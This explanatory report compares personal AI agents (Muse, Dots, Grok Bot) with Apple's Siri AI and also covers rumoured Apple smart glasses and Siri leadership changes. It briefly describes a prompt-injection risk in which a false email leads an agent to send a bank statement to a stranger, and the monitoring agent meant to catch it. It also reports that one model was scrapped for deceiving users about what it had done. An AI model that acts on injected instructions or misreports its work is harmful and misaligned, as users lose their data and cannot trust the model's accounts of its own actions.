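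A second agent, called the Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. If a false email led Muse to try to send the shopper's bank statement to a stranger, the Sentinel could stop the message. This is a better design than relying on Muse to check its own actions, but the Sentinel is also an AI agent, so it can presumably make mistakes.

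Muse can log in to a website without seeing the user's password, which Meta keeps in separate storage. Someone who hijacked the agent through prompt injection couldn't make it reveal the password, but might still misuse an account it had already logged in to.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. Users who don't want Meta to train its AI models on those conversations have to opt out. Meta also planned to add a Confidential VM by the end of 2026, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. If it works as described, even Meta won't be able to read its contents, and Apple will find it harder to argue that Siri is the only agent its customers can trust with private data.

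Reviewers are divided on Muse. The summary of The Week's *Muse* (2026) calls the agent "genuinely impressive". Moore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, complains that it "wants to take the life out of your life", an objection more to Muse's purpose than to its performance. People differ on whether a task such as choosing a restaurant for friends is a chore or a pleasure.

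The Straits Times has also run a headline about "early safety mishaps" with Muse. Another headline on its site reports that Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, warned people not to give AI agents their financial account logins. Following that advice would rule out the simplest way for Muse to check whether the $120 had arrived.

### Dots

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September at its developer conference in San Francisco. A Dot is an agent within ChatGPT that appears as a colorful, fuzzy character the user can name. At first, individuals needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't have one. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI lifted the regional restriction on 2 December and added Dots to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. The rollout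 to Plus is gradual and limited to adults, and the Free and Go plans don't include a Dot, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026).

ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including businesses, and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Roughly eleven in twelve weekly users therefore pay nothing and can't have a Dot. The number of paying subscribers who have created one is unknown.

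### How a Dot keeps a goal going

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user starts by giving the Dot a goal, connecting the apps it needs and defining what it can do on its own. For the refund, the goal would be to get $120 back from the shop, and the connected app would be the shopper's mail. The shopper might let the Dot write to the shop about the order but forbid it to accept a voucher.

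After that, several things let the Dot carry on between conversations:

- It has its own cloud computer and browser, so closing ChatGPT doesn't stop the work.
- It has a memory. A shopper who mentions the voucher in a text message doesn't have to mention it again in the ChatGPT app, because both share the same memory and connected apps.
- It can contact the user first. OpenAI began testing text messages with American Pro subscribers on 28 October, and a Dot can text them when it has news.
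- It brings results back for the user to review.

On the day it introduced Dots, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to start an automation when something changes in a connected app. If a Dot can use the same feature, a new email from the shop could restart the refund case without the user sending a message or the Dot repeatedly checking the inbox.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that Dots launched on the GPT-6 Astra model and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. Users can also reach the same Dot through Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, adds that users can talk through problems with a Dot by voice, and that it gradually learns their preferences and the standard of work they expect.

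OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example very similar to the refund. A Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This goes further than the boots case because nobody had told the Dot to look for a refund. It would have to find the purchase, presumably from an emailed receipt, monitor the price and determine that the difference was worth claiming. OpenAI's other examples include catching a rise in an internet bill and watching several websites for an apartment within the user's budget.

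In the television example, the Dot reads and compares by itself, then asks for approval before it writes to the shop. Dots also ask for approval before other sensitive actions. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes further settings for when ChatGPT can read from a connected account and when it can act there. Users can also pause a Dot at any time.

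OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses. A shopper could then copy a Dot into an email conversation with a shop instead of giving it access to their whole mailbox. This would improve privacy, although strangers who learned the address could write to the Dot directly.

### What happened when a journalist tried one

Casey Newton of Platformer tested a Dot named Kicker around the time of the launch. It turned down a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy and answered questions from a bookkeeper. It also helped him fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

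The insurance form is the best evidence here that a Dot can choose its own steps, because the information was in several places and the Dot had to work out where to look for each part. Turning down the radio show carried more risk, because an invitation declined by mistake may not come again.

Newton called Dots highly capable and intuitive, and was more impressed with them than with the other agents he discussed. But his testing was limited, and a few successful office tasks aren't enough to judge how often a Dot fails over two weeks.

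The day before OpenAI introduced Dots, it announced that it had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. This fault is particularly bad in a standing task, because if an agent falsely reports that it has written to the shop, the shopper may wait another week before finding out. OpenAI's executives stressed that Dots would instead use GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. But in OpenAI's tests, Dots sometimes carried information from one task into another where it didn't belong.

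Usage limits may also affect what people do with a Dot. OpenAI didn't count Dots against paying users' allowances for the first month, and said it would announce terms for each plan afterwards. Long tasks are expensive for OpenAI to run, as they would be for Apple with Siri.

### Grok Bot

SpaceXAI developed Grok Bot with Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, and aims it more at offices than at homes. The company launched it as an early beta on desktop computers and iOS for subscribers to SuperGrok and paid Cursor plans. Grok Bot has its own usage allowance, so using it doesn't reduce a subscriber's allowance in Grok or Cursor. A version for large companies followed in early September, with access and network controls and a way to audit what the bots do, according to GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026).

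According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), a bot signs in to the tools its owner already uses and completes tasks across inboxes and apps. A chatbot, by contrast, can draft a reply to a shop, but the user still has to send it. Grok Bot can also use websites that have no suitable programming interface, such as a small shop's old returns page. The Straits Times reports that it can make phone calls too, so it could ring a shop that ignored its emails.

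GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026) reported in August that Grok Bot can run multi-step tasks inside X, Musk's social network. SpaceXAI's publicity gives the modest example of a user asking for a summary of recent bookmarks.

One person can have several bots. *马斯克押注AI代理赛道*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a lead bot that coordinates others, each with a job such as managing an inbox, filing expenses or fixing software bugs. The bots pass tasks to one another and share information, so the owner doesn't have to relay messages. They also share one cloud computer, which makes it easy to hand over files but probably keeps them less separate than individual machines would. One bot's mistake could therefore spread to the others' work.

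SpaceXAI's staff used the product before its release. According to the same article, the company's sales bots look for possible customers at night, draft emails to them and leave a list for people to approve in the morning. Other bots take receipts from Gmail and file them in expense reports. The sales example is sensible because the slow work is done overnight and a person still decides which emails are sent.

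Bots remember conversations and learn how their owner likes things done. SpaceXAI says they return "only" when something needs approval, but its announcement doesn't define what needs approval, so a user can't tell from it whether a bot would ask before accepting the shop's voucher.

Musk said in October that Grok Bot wouldn't depend on SpaceXAI's Grok models. Rakt (2026) reports in *Grok Bot* that the bot will be able to choose the most suitable model for each job, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or a Midjourney model. This could improve the results, but it makes it harder to judge how far to trust the bot. A shopper's emails might go to a company they never chose, and the bot's resistance to malicious instructions would depend on which model read them.

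Nearly all the evidence that Grok Bot works well comes from SpaceXAI, which says the prototype "took off across the company". But on launch day Musk said SpaceXAI would widen the test after fixing basic problems found in early testing. The product was still in early beta on 20 September, when *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026) explained how to try it. There is no equivalent of Newton's test of Dots for Grok Bot, so its list of abilities deserves more caution than those of Muse and Dots.

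### Google, Anthropic and smaller companies

Apple has more competitors than the three in Gurman's report. Google, which is also a supplier to Siri AI, overhauled its agent, Tasks, in the week of 16 November, and Tasks can now make phone calls on a user's behalf. Anthropic released its agent, Duet, as a research preview on 21 October and widened the test the following month. Smaller products include Town, which lets people delegate work by messaging an avatar, and Instinct, a personal agent that also works through messages.

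### What another company's agent can do on an iPhone

On the iPhone, Muse, ChatGPT and Grok Bot are ordinary apps. iOS keeps each app's data separate, so Muse can't open the bank's app, press its buttons or read the balance. An app can send notifications, open a link in another app, and ask for access to the user's photos, contacts, calendar and location. But it can't read the user's conversations in Messages, and iOS suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them.

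The Mac is more open than the iPhone, so Apple added its new warnings there. It hasn't needed similar ones on the iPhone because iOS has no permission that lets one app control the others.

The agents get around this by using the phone app mainly for giving instructions and approving actions. The agent runs on a cloud computer and connects to the user's accounts over the internet. Since 27 October, for instance, ChatGPT users have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar. ChatGPT can then find the shop's email in the same mailbox that Siri AI searches, without using the phone's own copy.

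Text messages work in a similar way. An iPhone owner can text a Dot through iMessage like any other contact, using a messaging company called Linq. OpenAI says this gives neither the Dot nor OpenAI access to the user's other conversations, so the Dot can't search Messages for a delivery notice from the shop.

An agent in the cloud can handle much of the refund under these limits. It can read the shop's email, wait until the eleventh day and write to the shop. The shopper might have to send it the photo of the postal receipt or give it access to the photo library, which is a small obstacle. Checking the bank account is a bigger one. ChatGPT lets users in the United States connect financial accounts, which might solve the problem if a Dot can use that connection. Otherwise the agent would probably have to sign in to the bank's website, and the bank might text the shopper's phone a code that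 the agent can't read.

Apple controls the other route, in which Siri AI uses an action such as Find Payment to check the account on the phone, so the shopper doesn't have to give anybody a bank password. Another company's agent can't call that action directly, search the Spotlight index, or see what the user is looking at in another app. Apple could give a Siri agent all of this access, along with permission to start running in the background whenever a task required it.

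That would be a considerable advantage for tasks that depend on the phone, such as finding a message, using a banking app or moving a photo between apps. It would matter much less for the jobs that have made Muse popular. An agent doesn't need to see inside other apps to reserve a table, book a flight or summarize the news, because a browser and a few connected accounts are enough. A cloud agent also works for people who have an iPhone and a Windows computer, or who later switch to Android.

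The two approaches could be combined. Meta could presumably declare an action for Siri AI that passes a task to Muse. A user could then ask Siri for the refund, and Muse would spend the next two weeks pursuing it. People would still speak to Apple's assistant first, but Meta would do the more valuable part of the work.

In the European Union, Apple's control of the iPhone has so far helped its competitors, because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones there while Apple's dispute with the Commission remains unresolved. Dots became available in the EU on 2 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced Muse's arrival there on 7 December and suggested uses such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps.

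### The agents beside Siri

The last column of the table combines Gurman's report with Apple's job listings, which may describe a different product.

| | Muse | Dots | Grok Bot | Siri AI as shipped | Siri agent as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 11 August 2026, as an early beta | 14 September 2026, as a beta | Late 2027 at the earliest |
| Price | Free, with paid plans for heavier use | From $20 a month, as part of ChatGPT Plus | Part of paid Grok and Cursor plans | Included with supported devices | Unknown |
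| Availability | US, and the EU since December | Worldwide in supported regions | Desktop and iOS; countries unknown | Not in mainland China or on iPhones in the EU | Unknown |
| Model | Muse Spark at launch | GPT-6 Astra at launch | Not limited to Grok models, according to Musk | Apple Foundation Models, built with Google | Unknown |
| Continues without a new command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
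| How it acts | Cloud computer, browser, connected apps | Cloud computer, browser, more than 4,000 apps | Shared cloud computer, websites, phone calls | Actions that apps declare | App actions and computer use, probably |
| What it remembers | Personal details and preferences | Preferences, feedback and earlier work | Conversations and working habits | Conversation history; it also searches the user's content | What the user wants done |
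| When it asks | Before emails, purchases and other sensitive actions | Before sensitive actions, including purchases | When something "needs your approval"; details unknown | When the app or system requires confirmation | Unknown |
| Number of users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not released |

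## Smart glasses that control iPhone apps through Siri AI

A week after his newsletter about Ternus and Federighi, Gurman reported that Apple plans to sell smart glasses that control iPhone apps through Siri AI. Apple has not announced any glasses. If the report is right, the app actions in iOS 27.3 will also have to work for people who can't see what Siri is doing.

### The report of 15 November

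Gurman published the story in Power On and posted parts of it on X. Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026) quotes him calling app control the "flagship feature". The wearer would book an Uber, reserve a table or order a coffee by speaking, and the apps would run on a paired iPhone.

The Japanese article *Appleのスマートグラス、目玉は「Siriからアプリ操作」か* (すまほん!!, 2026) adds Lyft, Amazon and the cinema ticket app Fandango to the services people at Apple have in mind. Apple's own apps would handle calls, messages, directions, translation, reminders and music. iMore's *Apple’s rumored glasses need a Siri AI I can actually rely on* (2026) notes that none of the outside companies has confirmed a partnership.

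Apple employees call the prototypes, code-named N50, "AirPods for your face". They are slightly thinner than Meta's second-generation Ray-Ban glasses and have cameras but no augmented reality display. According to Inquisitr, the cameras would act as sensors for AI and accessibility features and would not take photos. The glasses run a pared-down version of visionOS 28, the Vision Pro's next operating system, on a processor based on older Apple Watch chips. They need a recent iPhone and won't work with Android.

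Apple aims to show the glasses at WWDC in June 2027 and ship them by the end of that year. Gurman wrote that much of the hardware is largely final but that late software makes both dates uncertain.

The accounts don't identify Gurman's sources. He reports a flat three-pin charging connector "roughly the size of a Tic Tac" near the end of the left arm, so someone has evidently described a prototype to him in detail. He also says Apple opened Siri AI to all developers partly so they would be ready for the glasses. That motive is harder to check, though Apple's own examples did include checking a delivery and placing an order. Gurman compares the preview with how Apple encouraged augmented reality apps on the iPhone before the Vision Pro came out. That precedent is mixed because the $3,499 headset has struggled to find buyers.

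### What earlier rumors said

The reported launch date for Apple's first smart glasses has slipped from 2026 to 2027. In May 2025, Gurman (2025) wrote in *Apple is developing specialized chips for glasses, new Macs, and AI servers* that Apple was designing a chip for the glasses. MIXED's *Apple's first smart glasses set to arrive in 2026* relayed his report that Apple wanted to launch them by the end of 2026. Road to VR's *Apple Reportedly Accelerates Smart Glasses Development Amid Wider Push for AI Hardware* described a later plan to start production as early as December 2026 and begin sales in 2027.

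In July 2026, Gurman reported that Apple had delayed the glasses to late 2027 while it worked on privacy. In little more than a year, the target had slipped by about a year. It was unchanged in November, but by then software had become the main risk to meeting it.

Before November, 9to5Mac's *Apple will be launching its first pair of smart glasses next year* had already described glasses with voice control and a camera but no display, with which Siri could answer questions about the surroundings and translate signs. The emphasis on other companies' iPhone apps was new in November, and it connects the glasses to software that developers can already test.

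### From a film poster to two tickets

A wearer might see a film poster at a bus stop and say, "Get me two tickets for this on Saturday evening." The request combines two reported uses, asking about something in view and buying cinema tickets. None of the accounts describes Siri passing what the camera captures to another company's app, so that step is inferred. The table shows which of the other steps are reported and which are inferred.

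| Step | With the poster | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses capture the request | Microphones pick up the words and a camera captures the poster | Reported for voice requests and for questions about the surroundings |
| The glasses pass it to the iPhone | The phone receives the speech and the image | Inferred: the phone reportedly makes up for the glasses' limited processing power and memory |
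| A model interprets it | Siri AI reads the film's title and works out which Saturday the wearer means | Inferred from how Siri AI works on the iPhone |
| An iPhone app acts | The cinema app looks for showings and, once the wearer has chosen, buys the tickets | Reported: apps run on the phone and offer actions to Siri through App Intents |
| The result comes back | Siri speaks the choices, and later confirms the purchase | Inferred from the lack of a display |

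The interpretation could happen on the phone or on a Private Cloud Compute server. According to Kanchwala's *Apple Delays Smart Glasses Over Privacy Concerns, Aims To Avoid Meta's Mistakes*, Apple wants to process data on the device and rely less on cloud servers. A processor derived from old watch chips is unlikely to run a large model, so the iPhone would probably do much of that work. This might also explain why the glasses, like Siri AI itself, need a recent iPhone.

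The glasses have Wi-Fi, so a wearer who walks away from the phone could theoretically keep listening to audio. The cinema app would not be available, because Gurman says the glasses could work without the phone only for functions that don't use third-party apps.

### Why the glasses need more dependable app control

On an iPhone, someone buying the same tickets can see the title, cinema, time and price together, and can tap another cinema if Siri has picked the wrong one. Someone wearing the glasses hears one detail at a time and has nothing to tap. A phone's screen could fit twelve showings at three cinemas, but Siri would need a minute to read them out at five seconds each, and few people would remember the first by the time they heard the last. Siri therefore has to pick two or three to mention, and its choice matters more than on a phone because the wearer doesn't see what it left out.

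The request can also go wrong before it reaches the app. A bus may drown out the word "Saturday", or Siri may mistake the poster for one from an earlier film in the series. A user who types the title into the cinema app avoids both problems.

The usual fallbacks are also less useful on glasses. When Siri AI can't finish a task on the iPhone, it can open the right app and let the user do the rest. Someone wearing glasses would have to take out the phone to do that, so they could just as well have started on the phone. Computer use isn't an easy substitute for a missing action either, because the phone is probably locked in a pocket and the wearer couldn't watch the agent tap through the app or stop it before it pressed "Buy".

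The glasses depend on developers declaring the right actions and on Siri calling them correctly. iMore doubts that either will go smoothly at first, even with more than two million apps in the App Store. It compares the glasses with the iPhone Duo, Apple's foldable phone, which many apps still aren't properly adapted for. MacDailyNews' *Apple bets on Siri AI app integrations as the core appeal* (2026) is more optimistic about the product, but agrees that its success depends on how thoroughly developers adopt the integrations and how reliable Siri is.

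Glasses would work very well for requests that need only a one-sentence answer and leave the user nothing to choose or approve. The shopper waiting for a refund, for example, could ask whether the $120 had arrived. Apple would do well to start with requests like this, though ordering a coffee would make a better advertisement.

### Confirming a purchase by ear

None of the accounts of Gurman's report describes how a wearer would approve a purchase. Siri could read the order back: "Two tickets for Saturday at 7:40, at the cinema on Mill Road, for $34. Shall I buy them?" It would also have to name the film, because it identified the film from the poster and may have got it wrong, in which case the wearer could approve tickets for the wrong one.

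People nearby can hear a spoken "yes", and the microphones might pick up somebody else's. Some AirPods already let wearers answer Siri by nodding or shaking their head, and a similar gesture might work with glasses. Someone who also wears an Apple Watch has a small screen available, and can already approve payments by pressing the watch's side button twice. Apple could use either method, but nobody has reported that it plans to.

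Longer or more expensive orders would still be difficult. Choosing cinema seats by ear, for example, is tedious compared with picking them from a plan on a screen. Siri could find the showing and leave the seats and payment until the wearer next picks up the phone. This would be safer, but the wearer would need the phone to finish the order.

A Siri agent might suit the glasses better than the ticket request suggests. The wearer could ask it to pursue the refund while walking home, and the agent could wait to ask about the voucher until the wearer was holding the phone. The glasses report is about requests that Siri carries out at once, so Apple could release the glasses without an agent.

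### What Meta and Google offer

Meta has a head start in glasses, but its reported list of connected apps is shorter than Apple's. *Apple's first smart glasses will reportedly put Siri and iPhone apps front* (Keverenge, 2026) names Spotify and Audible among the services that already work with Meta's glasses. Meta also plans to bring its Muse agent to them. Google has demonstrated Gemini booking an Uber and preparing a DoorDash order on Google's own glasses. As Keverenge notes, Apple wouldn't be the first to offer voice-controlled services on glasses, so its advantage would have to come from how many apps it connects and how much Siri can do in each.

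Apple's control of the iPhone would help with that, because the glasses could use actions developers had already written for Siri AI on the phone, whereas Meta has to arrange its own connections. But Apple would be selling only to iPhone owners, while the glasses from Google and Samsung support both iPhones and Android phones.

Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses make it easier to check an order because they have a small screen in the right lens. A journalist for The Verge looked a colleague in the eye while she wore them and could tell she was looking at something, but couldn't see the display. The glasses also come with a wristband that senses finger gestures, as UploadVR had reported before their launch. A wearer could read the film's title and the price on the screen, then approve them with a gesture instead of speaking. Apple's reported design has better access to apps but no equivalent way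 to check what Siri is about to do in them.

Meta's ordinary Ray-Ban glasses have no screen, so they share much of this difficulty. It matters less when people play a song or an audiobook, because the wearer hears a wrong choice immediately and loses only a few seconds. Mistakes will matter more if Muse can also make purchases from the glasses.

### People in front of the camera

Meta's glasses can record bystanders without their consent through a small camera that is easy to miss. A light comes on during recording, and in July 2026 Meta said it would disable the camera remotely if someone tampered with the light. Gurman reported that month that such measures had not settled the privacy concerns, and that Apple was delaying its own glasses partly to avoid the same criticism.

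The criticism goes beyond covert filming. TechSpot's *Apple's smart glasses may be delayed as the company wrestles with privacy* (2026) mentions reports that data labelers had reviewed intimate recordings from Meta's glasses. If so, strangers could see a bystander's image even if the wearer never published it. New York has also become the first state to ban smart glasses in courtrooms, to prevent secret recording of proceedings.

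In July, Apple was reportedly considering two designs, one without a camera and one with a camera that could collect information for AI features but couldn't take photos or videos. The November account of cameras as sensors suggests that Apple has settled on the second, although it was still testing further privacy features. A camera-free pair would better protect bystanders' privacy, but Siri couldn't then read the poster, translate a sign or suggest a meal from what is in the fridge.

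Apple also reportedly plans to leave out facial recognition and bar contractors from reviewing footage. TechSpot adds that the company wouldn't use images from the glasses to train AI. The glasses also wouldn't have a mode that continuously analyzes the surroundings, which Meta is reportedly developing. Omitting this mode would protect bystanders, but it would also limit an agent. If the wearer walked past a poster for a film they wanted to see, the glasses wouldn't detect it unless the wearer asked.

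These are good limits if Apple keeps to them, but bystanders can't see them. A camera that saves nothing looks much like one that records. The prototypes have a front light, which Inquisitr says shows when the glasses are in use or charging. Testers can charge the glasses while wearing them, so if the light looked the same in both cases, a bystander wouldn't know whether the glasses were in use. Apple could fix this with different colors or patterns, though people would still have to learn them.

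The light also has to be hard to bypass. AppleInsider's *Lightweight Apple Glasses rumored for WWDC 2027 reveal* (2026) mentions possible privacy features built around the Secure Exclave, a protected area separate from the main operating system. If the exclave controlled the light, malicious software elsewhere on the glasses might be unable to use the camera without turning on the light. Someone could still cover the light with tape, so the glasses would also need to detect when it is blocked.

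One earlier rumor is hard to reconcile with a camera that takes no photos. 9to5Mac expected that wearers could ask Siri to save an image of something and remind them about it later, a feature it connected with leaked Mac software. This would be useful for the film poster, particularly if tickets weren't on sale yet, but the image might include the person standing beside it. Apple could avoid storing a photo by keeping only the film's title and the date, which are all the reminder needs.

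## Siri's leadership and the way iOS 28 is being built

Both the smart glasses and the agent depend on Apple's Siri team. Its head, Mike Rockwell, who led the work on Siri AI, is reportedly thinking of giving up the job in 2027 or leaving Apple altogether. According to other reports from the same autumn, Apple has changed its schedule for developing iOS 28, begun to run the company more leanly and cut what some engineers may spend on AI tools. Most of these changes have no proven connection with the agent.

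### How Federighi came to control AI

John Giannandrea joined Apple in 2018 and ran its AI work until December 2025. Early in 2025, a group of top executives met without Tim Cook to address Apple's problems with AI, according to MacDailyNews' *The wake-up call* (2026). iClarified's *Apple Held Secret Meeting to Address AI Crisis and Siri Delays* (2026) reports that the meeting led to a change in Siri's leadership. Rockwell took charge of rebuilding Siri that March, nine months before Giannandrea stepped down.

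When Apple (2025) announced Giannandrea's departure on 1 December, it listed his team's responsibilities as foundation models, search and knowledge, machine learning research, and AI infrastructure, but not Siri. In the same announcement, Cook credited Federighi with overseeing the work on a more personalized Siri, so Federighi was responsible for Siri before he took over the rest of Apple's AI.

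Apple gave him foundation models, research, and AI safety and evaluation, under a new vice president, Amar Subramanya. The rest of Giannandrea's organization went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services. By elimination, that should be search and knowledge and AI infrastructure, although Apple didn't spell this out.

In August 2026, three months before the November job listings, Apple advertised a job for an agentic AI manager in a team called AI, Search & Knowledge Platforms. If that team belongs to the part that Khan and Cue received, some of the people working on agents don't report to Federighi, and Ternus would have to press more than one executive to speed up the work. But Apple may have moved the team since then.

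Apple's official biography of Craig Federighi, from before Ternus took over, says that he leads the core AI work, including foundation models and Siri. He also leads the teams that develop privacy and security protections. He therefore has a large say in both how fast Apple builds an agent and how safe it has to be. This should prevent a long fight between two departments, but if Federighi gets the balance wrong, only Ternus can overrule him.

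### Rockwell, Subramanya and Marineau

Rockwell is vice president of Siri engineering. Before taking over Siri, he led the development of the Vision Pro headset and brought it to market. Siri AI came out 18 months after he started the job.

Subramanya spent 16 years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then worked at Microsoft as corporate vice president of AI. He is now responsible for the models that Apple built with Google to run Siri AI. He is a vice president who reports to Federighi, and his remit is narrower than that of Giannandrea, who was a senior vice president. Fortune therefore overstated his role when it wrote, in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran* (Smith, 2025), that Apple was "handing the keys" of its AI strategy to him.

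Sebastien Marineau, one of Federighi's deputies, is the least known of the three. People inside Apple reportedly regard him as a possible successor to Federighi, but Kolacz writes that nothing suggests Federighi will leave and that planning for a successor is a very low priority for him.

In the refund example, Subramanya's teams would be responsible for the model that reads the shop's email and identifies its request for proof of postage. Siri's engineers, under Rockwell, would have to turn that model into an assistant that finds the photo of the receipt, asks the shopper before sending it and returns to the case on Thursday. Rockwell's plans matter so much because his engineers' job is closer to what Siri still lacks.

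### Whether Rockwell will leave

Gurman first reported in April 2026 that Rockwell was thinking of leaving. According to Rechsteiner, Gurman also said then that Rockwell was unlikely to go before Apple finished rebuilding Siri. Siri AI has been available since September, so Rockwell has less reason to stay, though the beta label suggests the work isn't quite done.

MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026) quotes Gurman's 8 November newsletter as saying that Rockwell "continues to seriously consider stepping down". Rockwell could give up Siri during 2027, perhaps for another job at Apple, or leave the company. Gurman called the possible move a major blow to Apple. The accounts of the newsletter don't explain why Rockwell might want to go, and Apple had not announced any change to his job by 6 December.

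Rechsteiner points to an earlier report as a reason for doubt. In December 2025, Gurman reported that Johny Srouji, then in charge of Apple's chips, might leave. Srouji promptly contradicted this in an internal memo and is now chief hardware officer. But someone who thinks about leaving may well decide to stay, especially if a better job comes up, so both reports could be accurate even if neither man leaves. The Rockwell report is a little stronger than a single rumor because Gurman repeated it after seven months, but it only describes what Rockwell is considering, and he may not know yet what he will do.

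The accounts also differ on who would take over:

- MacRumors has responsibility for Siri falling to one of two people.
- Rechsteiner expects Apple to divide Rockwell's duties between Subramanya and Marineau.
- Prior gives the main responsibility to Subramanya, with Marineau alongside him.
- A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *古尔曼：苹果Siri负责人考虑明年卸任，或离开公司* (2026), has the two men sharing only part of the work.

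All four accounts are based on the same newsletter, so they are probably different readings of one sentence. Most of them suggest a split between the two men.

A split along the lines of their present jobs would give Subramanya more of the AI and Marineau more of the software around it, but the same failure in an agent can come from either half. If Siri never follows up the refund, the model may have wrongly classified the case as closed, or the system may have failed to restart the task. Each manager could reasonably blame the other's half, and Federighi would have to settle the dispute. A single head of Siri would have to fix the problem in either case.

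Apple has already lost senior people from Siri without stopping the release of Siri AI. *Latest blow to Apple* (MacDailyNews, January 2026) reported that a senior Siri executive and at least four AI researchers had left, and Siri AI came out less than eight months later. Replacing the person in charge would probably be harder. If Rockwell left in the spring of 2027, his successors would have well under a year before the earliest date reported for the agent. They would at least start with a working assistant, which Rockwell did not have in March 2025.

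### Six weeks of coding and two of integration

Apple usually divides its yearly work on iOS into three eight-week stages, which mobiFlip's *Apple iOS 28* (2026) calls M1, M2 and M3. Engineers write new features in the first four weeks of each stage. They spend the other four on what Apple reportedly calls convergence, integrating those features into the system and getting them to work together.

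In the first stage of iOS 28, iPadOS 28 and macOS 28, engineers reportedly had six weeks for coding and exploring ideas, up from four, and two weeks for integration, down from four. The stage still lasted eight weeks. Gurman's report covers only that stage, so the last two rows of the table show what would happen under different assumptions about the other stages.

| | Weeks of coding | Weeks of integration |
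|---|---|---|
| A usual stage | 4 | 4 |
| The first stage of iOS 28 | 6 | 2 |
| Three usual stages | 12 | 12 |
| iOS 28, if only the first stage changes | 14 | 10 |
| iOS 28, if all three stages change | 18 | 6 |

If Apple returns to its usual pattern after the first stage, total coding time rises by only 17%. The 50% increase would apply to all of iOS 28 only if Apple used the new split at every stage.

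Staff like the change. They have longer to work out an idea before committing to it, according to Rechsteiner (2026) in *Apple stellt angeblich Entwicklung von iOS 28 um*. The extra time should be particularly useful for something as unfamiliar as an agent. A team might spend four weeks building a way for Siri to pursue a refund, discover that it asks the shopper too many questions, and still have two weeks to try another approach. On the old schedule, the team would have had to integrate the bad version or drop the feature until the next stage.

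The drawback comes in the last two weeks, when engineers have to integrate three weeks' worth of new code each week, up from one. Suppose one team programs Siri to check for the shop's reply while another changes how Mail sorts messages from companies. Each feature works when its own team tests it. Once both are in the same system, Mail files the reply somewhere Siri doesn't check, and the shopper never hears about it. With only two weeks, engineers are more likely to miss the problem or put off fixing it. By the next stage, other features may depend on the faulty one, so fixing it takes longer.

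How serious this is depends partly on whether engineers combine their work during the six weeks. If they do, they will find many of the conflicts before the formal integration period starts. Blake (2026), in *Apple’s iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up*, also cautions that the report doesn't show that Apple will test iOS 28 less overall. The remaining stages and the public beta give Apple more chances to catch faults, though fixing one late can force it to delay a feature.

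Rechsteiner writes that much better coding agents apparently made the new split possible, but Kolacz describes this explanation as a guess by 9to5Mac. The guess is reasonable, because a tool that can read the whole system and find conflicts between two features might let engineers do four weeks of integration in two. But the same tools also let engineers write more code in the first six weeks, and all of it has to be integrated.

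According to Gurman, the second stage was due to begin on 9 November, when Apple would start finalizing which features go into the updates. Eight weeks earlier, on 14 September, Apple released iOS 27. If the other stages follow without a break, the second would end in early January and the third at the end of February, about three months before WWDC. Holidays will probably push those dates back a little.

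### The reorganization of September 2026

Bloomberg reported Ternus's plans for a faster, leaner company on 29 September. MacTechNews' *Ternus baut Apple um* (2026) covers the report in detail. Under the plans, Apple would stick less closely to spring and autumn launches and release products when they were ready. It would also experiment more with new kinds of product.

The "fewer layers" mentioned in some summaries refer mainly to hardware. Before Ternus became chief executive, Apple put Srouji in charge of all hardware, moved the hardware teams closer together, and reduced the levels of management between hardware engineers and the company's leaders. The account describes no similar change in Federighi's software teams.

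The staffing and budget plans apply more widely. According to the same account, Ternus showed a slide of how Apple's workforce had grown each year and argued that the company had to do more with fewer employees. For 2027, Apple planned smaller budget increases, roughly constant headcount and lower marketing spending. It had also dismissed many managers in the preceding weeks and given them little time to find another job at Apple. Managers described the work as more hectic.

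Apple made further changes in October, promoting people from within to replace retiring executives, according to AppleInsider's *Ternus shuffles more Apple roles as long-time executives look to retire* (2026). Giving Rockwell's duties to Subramanya and Marineau would fit that pattern.

If Apple is keeping its headcount roughly constant, it has to make room for agent engineers by leaving other posts empty or moving staff. Its listings for agent jobs are therefore a better sign of its priorities than they would be at a company hiring in every area.

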